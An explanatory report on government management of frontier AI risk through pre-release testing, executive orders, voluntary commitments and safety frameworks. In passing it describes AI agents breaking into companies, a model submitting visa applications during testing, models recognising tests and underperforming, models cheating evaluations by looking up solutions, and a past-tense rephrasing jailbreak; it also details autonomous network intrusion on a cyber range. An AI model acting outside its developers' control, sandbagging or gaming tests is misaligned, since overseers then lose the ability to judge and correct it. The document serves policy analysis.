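# How governments manage AI risk with developers: testing, responsibility rules, scientific advice and security practice

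## What can a government do about AI risk, and why does it need the developers?

Governments try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by influencing the few companies that build it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers are the companies or institutes that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. A policy instrument is a tool, such as a test, law, contract or subsidy, that a government uses to try to change what developers do.

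Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models a little differently, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose the word "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous, and they wanted rules to apply to a model before anyone had shown that it was.

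### The dangers at issue

Most government action on frontier models responds to four dangers. One is hacking, since a model that finds flaws in software can help its user repair them or break in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyber operations. Another danger is biological or chemical attack, since a model might give an untrained person the help needed to make a weapon. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule this out.

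A system may also act outside its developers' control. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported a State Department spokesman's account of an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the first action of the Trump administration's AI task force. A few months earlier, rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The last risk is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

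AI also causes other kinds of harm, and legislators spend much of their time on those. In *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI counted over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Their subjects ranged from deepfakes to biased decision software. Only a small share of the bills were aimed at frontier developers.

### Why the state depends on developers

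A government that wants to know how dangerous a model is usually has to ask the company that made it. Developers know which data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information never becomes public. Some of the reasons are legitimate, since disclosure could reveal trade secrets or make a model less secure. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material.

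Outsiders cannot easily build a frontier model to study. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing one cost hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and skilled people. Costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. A large state could afford that, but it would still need the engineers and the chips, most of which the developers already have. Leading developers also have internal systems that are more capable than anything on sale, so an official who studies the public product is studying a less capable system.

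The developer therefore tends to learn of a danger first. The 2025 worry about weapons came from tests on models the public could not yet use.

State testing bodies narrow the gap somewhat. The US Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026. Britain's UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and does research. Even these bodies rely on industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI. This benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. Independent scientists are in much the same position as officials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety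 Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers, includes a request that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers, because research on the risks needs the evidence.

Developers also have to do much of the safety work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists safety tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. It also argues that because there are few such firms, the state can keep track of them by law without a massive increase in its own capacity. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) is less hopeful, because control over frontier AI is spread across the model, the computing power, the application and the place of use, often in different countries, and no organisation controls the whole chain. A government that deals only with developers will miss the cloud companies and the businesses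 that build products with the models.

Even complete access to a developer's files would not tell a government everything about a model's risks, because developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability.

### The four resources of a government

In 1983, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, proposed sorting all the tools a government can use into four groups, known by the acronym NATO (Page and McLean, *Christopher Hood*, 2025). Nodality is a position at the centre of information networks that lets a government give and receive information. Authority is the legal power to command, forbid and demand answers. Treasure is money, or anything else the state can exchange. Organisation is a stock of people, skills, land, buildings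 and technology (IPPA, *The Policy Instrument Approaches*, 2017).

A government can use each resource to find things out or to change behaviour. Hood called the tools for finding out detectors and the tools for changing behaviour effectors. A law that makes developers report accidents is authority working as a detector, while a law that fines them for an unsafe release is authority working as an effector. The main measures for frontier AI fit the scheme roughly like this:

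| Measure | What it is | Main resource |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Examination of a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before the public can use it | Organisation; also authority where a law compels access |
| Developers' promises | Undertakings to a government or the public, including safety frameworks: published rules that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities | Information |
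| Legal duties and liability | Rules with penalties, and payment for harm | Authority |
| Audit | A check by someone outside the responsible team on whether a developer follows its stated rules and whether they work | Authority if the law demands it, otherwise information |
| Incident reporting | Notice to the state that something has gone wrong | Authority or information, as a detector |
| Protection of model weights | Security standards, warnings about thieves, technical help | Organisation, information and authority |
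| Purchasing and subsidy | Conditions in contracts and grants | Money |
| Scientific advice | Expert panels and assessments of the evidence | Information, as a detector |
| Practices from nuclear, chemical and aviation security | Inspection, licensing and verification, which means establishing by evidence, not by trust, that a party keeps an agreement | Authority and organisation, often shared between states |

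Most measures draw on more than one of Hood's categories. Government testers, for example, fall under organisation, but without authority they see only the models that developers agree to show them. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), which applies Hood's categories to AI, takes up the argument that analysts should study mixes of instruments rather than single ones.

Hood himself asked whether collecting tools of government was any more useful than collecting stamps. Page and McLean report his answer that it probably had little practical use beyond making sense of complexity and perhaps getting policymakers to think a bit more. But his distinction between detectors and effectors does seem useful for AI, because developers hold most of the evidence. A government with many effectors and few detectors can pass a law or cancel a contract and still have little idea whether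 it has acted on the right problem.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer plans to train a new frontier model called Heron, which will need a great deal of computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests rules based on the amount of computing power used: risk assessments and government approval in advance, usage reports from data centres, and a check that a model must pass before release. Under these rules, the state would know that a large training run was coming and who was behind it, but neither the state nor the developer would know what Heron would be able to do. In the United States, the Biden administration introduced a modest version of this by ordering reporting on large computing clusters, but the Trump administration repealed the order.

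Once training begins, the model's weights exist and can be stolen. A security service can pass on warnings or help defend the data centre, and a law could set a minimum standard of protection. The developer also chooses the training data. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which filtering this data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Officials would not know whether Heron's developer had filtered its data unless the developer told them.

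Next, the developer's staff test Heron, and they may well start using it inside the company before its release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. The state would then know what rules Heron had to meet and would be told of any serious incident. It would get the full test results only if the developer shared them or an employee came forward, so Anderljung and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the ways to help regulators see what happens inside these companies.

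Government testers may be able to examine a model shortly before release. Under US Executive Order 14409, if the developer agrees, they can have access to a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before selected partners receive it. These tests give the government the first evidence it has gathered itself. However, the evidence covers only what the testers thought to look for, and Heron may behave differently under test. In the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues, the developer then releases the model freely, releases it with safeguards or holds it back, depending on the assessed risk. Where no law gives the government a veto, the developer makes that decision.

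After release, many people try Heron in ways that no tester foresaw. Researchers have found, for instance, that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. The government now learns quickly from incident reports and outside studies, and it can fine the developer, change its own contracts or leave victims to sue. But hospitals and banks may already have built Heron into their services, and repairs will disrupt those services. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

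The government knows least about Heron when it would be easiest to stop. By the time the government has good evidence, many people depend on the model. No single policy tool solves this problem.

### Voluntary and binding measures

A voluntary measure is one that a developer may decline or leave without legal penalty. A binding measure is a legal requirement with a penalty for breach. SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are binding. The accord between the Trump administration's AI task force and six companies is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports that they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the accord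 "nonbinding" even with its new deadlines. *Who Can Say No?* includes the verdict that agreements of this kind among the laboratories bind nobody, and that nobody can slow the laboratories down.

A developer can be legally free to refuse a government request and still face consequences for refusing. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. By October, Conner (2026) had described the US testing framework as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, although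 the White House had still not published the framework.

Developers also know that a government can follow a request with an order. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

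### Five tests of feasibility

Feasibility is whether a government can actually carry a measure out, and it turns on five things.

Officials first need a law that lets them act. A compulsory licence for new models could not rest on Executive Order 14409 alone, because section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for one. The legal basis for the Anthropic directive is harder to judge because the government did not disclose the text, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* points out, and Anthropic could say only that the directive cited "national security authorities".

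Technical capacity means that someone knows how to do what a measure requires. For example, a rule requiring developers to prove the numerical probability that a model will help someone build a weapon would fail today, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind.

A measure also has to work given developers' incentives. A request that one company delay its release for more tests will probably fail if its competitors carry on and take its customers.

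A government also needs to be able to check compliance. A ban on training with material about dangerous pathogens fails if no outsider can inspect the training data.

Political support is the last test and the least stable. A federal licensing law has poor prospects under the current president. His order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". Yet within two weeks, Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported the view that the same administration had moved to create a licensing regime.

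### Whether to act early or wait

The main disagreement is about when to regulate. Those who would wait argue that early rules go out of date as the field changes. For example, some existing rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which such a threshold does not measure. Preventive rules also require legislators to predict harms, and for a technology with so many uses, their predictions may be far too broad. Anthropic made this kind of complaint about the June directive, saying in a statement carried by The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new deployments by frontier developers. Another argument for waiting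 is that a country that slows its own developers may fall behind a rival that does not.

Supporters of early action answer that some harms cannot be undone. Compensation after an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen comes too late to help much, and the Institute for Law & AI adds that victims bear the losses first and must then seek compensation through slow and uncertain legal processes. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month, so a parliament that waits for proof before drafting will finish long after the proof arrives. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough, and they too warned against overregulation.

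Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting can leave society exposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a practical version of this choice. Congress could keep testing voluntary and accept gaps if major developers decline to take part, or it could require tests of certain models before release. Those who want to act now and those who want to wait for more evidence disagree most about licences and vetoes. They have less reason to disagree about incident reports and access for testers, because these produce evidence that the first group already wants to act on and the second is waiting for. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures of this type. Most are so recent that Bengio and colleagues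 are uncertain how useful they are in practice.

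## How does government testing before release work, and what has it achieved?

Testing before release gives a government its own evidence about a frontier model while the developer can still change the model. In the United States and Britain, developers take part voluntarily, and the testing bodies themselves cannot demand access to an unreleased model or block its release.

### From agreement to release

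Before testing begins, the government and the developer agree, typically in a memorandum of understanding, on which models the government will see and how it will protect what it learns. The company behind Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, would probably sign one long before it finished Heron, because such agreements cover a developer's major models in general.

The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version that the public will never use. The public version normally refuses to help someone break into a hospital's network, but a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked against one wording of the request. Testers therefore want to know what the model could do if the safeguard failed. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May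 2026 notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The testers can then measure how well Heron breaks into networks and, separately, how hard it is to get the public version to do so.

Cyber tests are the most realistic, because engineers can build a test network and let the model attack it without hurting anyone. These tests usually take place in a cyber range. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a simulated network of machines, services and flaws, arranged by experts so that an attacker must complete a chain of steps from first access to the final goal.

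Biological and chemical tests are less realistic, because no responsible tester will make a nerve agent to see whether a model's instructions work. Testers instead ask the model questions that specialists find hard, have it look for the fault in a laboratory procedure, or compare how far beginners get on a similar but harmless task with and without the model's help. A high score shows that the model has knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but it is much harder to establish whether a novice could use that knowledge with real equipment.

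Test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post on cheating in tests of AI agents. For instance, a model that looks up the published solution to a hacking exercise gets a good score without having the skill. A model that recognises a test may also hold back and score below its ability.

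The testers report what they find to the developer. If they got past Heron's safeguards, the company can train the model to refuse the requests that got through, add a filter that screens conversations, fix the surrounding software or restrict the model to selected customers. Ideally the testers then try again. The developer decides when to release the model. Testing can continue after that, because the American agreements also cover models already on the market.

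### The American agreements

The US arrangement dates from 2024, when CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing the test findings.

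On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* presents the announcement as a sharp change of course, since the administration had until then favoured rapid innovation without guardrails in order to beat China.

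By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave no breakdown by model, danger or result, so the figure is evidence that the centre had regular access to models, but not of what it did with that access. Officials from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which may be the only places where a specialist in real weapons programmes can discuss the most relevant details.

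CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of what NIST calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors, and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries. Because the government expects one small body both to look for dangers in American models and to defend their makers against foreign rules, a foreign regulator would have some reason to discount its reassurances.

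### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a separate route for models with strong hacking ability. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. The Treasury leads, together with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations, and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST. The text does not mention CAISI.

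Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Classification makes it harder for a hostile state to learn which abilities worry the NSA most, or for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold. But it also prevents outside experts from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

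Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework. Developers cannot look up the threshold, so the White House had the agencies design a procedure for companies to ask whether a model still in development crosses it. If it does, the company can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".

The 30 days are counted back from when the partners get access, so officials may see a model well over a month before the public does. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered a single week would still be within the wording. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had 90 days. A month is ample time to run an existing automated test, but it is short for a study with human beginners or for building a new test when a model has an unexpected ability.

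Officials must protect what they receive, with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Participating companies may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

Under the last part of 3(b), the developer and the government together choose which partners get early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A bank or power company that can use a strong hacking model before criminals do has time to find and fix its own flaws. The order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities serves a similar purpose. Early access is also commercially valuable, and section 3 contains no criteria for who gets it.

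Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a licensing law and the executive could still rely on other powers, as it did with Anthropic later that month.

Section 3 doesn't say what should happen after a bad result. It gives officials no power to delay the release and doesn't require the developer to fix anything. The order also provides no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets. Because the threshold concerns only cyber ability, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

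### An unpublished framework and an unsettled office

Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it was developed in private and that many of its details were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check how long officials actually get with a model, or what they do when a result worries them. They also cannot easily confirm or refute Conner's description of the framework as "de facto" licensing.

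CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Its leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as director and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

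The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It had earlier published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, and its page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the centre needed no agreement to test it and had no American developer's secrets to protect. Reports on unreleased American models are harder to publish, but those are the reports needed to judge whether pre-release testing works.

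In October, control began to move toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

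The centre's current name dates from the same autumn. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence"; he prefers "super intelligence". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with a 120-day mandate under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

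The Force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Bessent's membership ties it to the testing framework, because the Treasury is one of the lead agencies under section 3. But its remit is much wider than testing. It is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and it has demanded incident reports from developers.

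### A British test in detail

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Like CAISI, it sees unreleased models only when developers agree. The American figures imply a budget of roughly $80 million a year. The most visible difference from CAISI is that UK AISI still publishes detailed results, including the weaknesses of its own tests.

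On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported on two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The report explains that an earlier test, "The Last Ones", had become too easy. The test simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence body.

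The hardest of them, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate Windows account systems for the company's offices, network managers and researchers. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design.

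Most cyber ranges contain an attack path that the builders planted, so they know a solution exists. The Zero Energy range had no planted path. Its builders had tried to make the network secure, and the model had to find something they had missed. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), presents the range as a test of whether a model can discover an attack path for itself.

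Each model started on a Linux machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. The testers told it to gain administrator control of the research section by recovering a particular password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. They gave it no other guidance and had disabled its cyber safeguards.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time.

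| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

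Several conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, and a real security team might have noticed 15 hours of probing. The testers had switched off a set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because the set worked poorly with the simulation's layers of virtual machines. The software updates dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

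That last mistake is the most serious because it removed a stage of the attack that the designers had intended. It probably does not explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and made no progress. Twelve runs are also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be a very large improvement on a predecessor that always failed.

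Other differences between the test and real life make the result harder to apply to real attacks, without clearly favouring either side. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines found in most organisations. Careless users and old machines tend to help an attacker. The institute also tested the models alone, so it did not measure how much they could help a skilled human.

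The public versions have their safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can keep trying. A thief who copied the weights would not need jailbreaks, because they could usually train the refusals away.

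Other developers may also publish weights with similar abilities. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, and it has since found a narrower gap. It cautions that these findings do not predict whether models with published weights will match the most recent jumps. If they do, organisations have perhaps a few months to prepare. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

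### Who tests first

The US government has asked to test new models before the UK gets access to them. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the executive order, the US government's 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", but the order does not specify whether an allied government's testers count as partners. If they do, a developer that followed the framework closely would make UK AISI wait.

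It is reasonable to let the Americans test first, because most of the companies are American and the NSA may want to judge a model's military value before details of it leave the country. But UK AISI has far more money than CAISI and, judging by what each has published lately, at least as much to contribute. A month's delay could push its findings past the release date, when fixing a model is more disruptive. Testing at the same time would avoid most of this problem if the two governments trusted each other with the results. Neither institute can compel access, so the developers have a large say in the outcome, though they have more to fear from the American government than from the British one.

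### Has testing changed a product or a release date?

There is good evidence that government testers have led developers to fix weaknesses in their products. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that staff of the American centre had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had also sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to changes. The American testers found the flaws after the product was public, so the case supports government testing in general more than testing before release.

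NIST credits its agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", but its notice contains no examples. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell how many repairs the 40-odd evaluations led to.

The evidence that government testing affects release dates is weaker. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 after a pause about a month earlier. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, attributes the pause to the model triggering safety protocols and does not mention a government test. The US government's interventions with OpenAI and Anthropic in June show that it can affect a release, but they do not show that test results were the reason.

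UK AISI published the Zero Energy results when both Astra models already had public versions, so the report could not have influenced the original decision to release them. But it gave the NCSC grounds to warn every organisation in the country. For a danger such as hacking, where potential victims can protect themselves, a warning may be worth as much as a change to the model. It would be worth much less for a biological weapon, because people cannot fix their own vulnerabilities the way they can patch software.

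### Secrecy, size and political control

There are fair reasons for some secrecy in the American system, but they don't justify everything that officials have withheld. A published list of the hacking abilities that worry the NSA would help attackers, and developers would share less if their trade secrets might leak. The US government could at least publish the procedural parts of its framework, such as the length of access and the steps that follow a bad result. UK AISI published success rates, costs and an embarrassing router error from a test that the NCSC had helped to design. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards.

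CAISSI's small size is harder to justify, and few people defend it. OpenAI has itself asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Running the tests is cheap, since a dozen attempts on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price. The expense is in employing people to design a range, notice when a model has cheated and work out what a score means, and they can earn far more at the companies they examine. Some people favour using approved outside assessors to fill the gap.

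Opinion on the move toward the White House is more evenly divided. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts making policy. Others think that being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more funding. Both effects are plausible. An adviser close to the president can get a worrying result acted on quickly, but is also easier to silence than a scientist at a standards agency. Outsiders had some chance of noticing political interference when the centre published its findings, but it stopped publishing them at about the time it began to need that protection.

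Testing concentrates on cyber partly because testers can measure it. They can watch a model break into a network, and Zero Energy suggests that the danger is real and growing fast. CAISSI's agreements still allow it to test for biological and chemical risks, but it has only $10 million a year, and the agencies that lead under the executive order have a mandate only for cyber. Neither the agreements nor that mandate covers loss of control. The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing needed no hacking skill to do it, so a model could do the same and still fall below the NSA's threshold.

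## What have developers promised, and do they keep their promises?

Besides access for testers, developers have promised governments measures such as outside audits, protection of model weights and, in some cases, a halt if a model becomes too dangerous. These promises are voluntary, and researchers have begun to check how well companies keep them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights and help outsiders report flaws. They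 would find ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and could not do, and study harms to society. The eighth was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which the companies presumably already intended to do.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September round also changed which models were covered. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best in the industry at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company slightly behind its rivals could release a new model that none of the promises covered. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

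The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone.

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check on whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the documents the 16 companies had published up to 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could raise its score simply by publishing more.

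The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Protection of model weights was the weakest area by far, averaging 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it, so the other five averaged only a little over 50%.

A zero here means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the companies with zeros also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. These scores are still a serious problem for anyone relying on the promise, because outsiders cannot tell a company that guards its weights well from one that does nothing.

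Public evidence cannot settle whether the commitments changed what companies did, even companies with high scores. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models before release without promising the White House it would. Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, and some of the wording is too vague to check. A company that promises to "empower" its safety team could point to almost anything as proof. The researchers recommend stating in advance what evidence would count, fitting each promise to the kind of company that makes it, and having companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

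### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies, including many from the earlier group, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The new group was more international, with signatories including Mistral AI, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

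The Seoul promises also went further than the American ones. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable". It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so one that tolerates a great deal of risk can easily keep the promise.

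A safety framework starts with an ability threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could manage without the model.

Suppose Heron's developer adopts this threshold. Its staff test whether Heron has reached it, perhaps in a study with beginners. If Heron has, the framework requires particular safeguards, such as a filter on conversations about pathogens and tighter security for the weights. A named committee or executive then decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company doesn't release Heron until they are.

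Someone has to use judgement at almost every step. "Meaningful" assistance has no numerical threshold, and a study with thirty beginners may produce unclear results. The person who decides also works for a company that has probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model.

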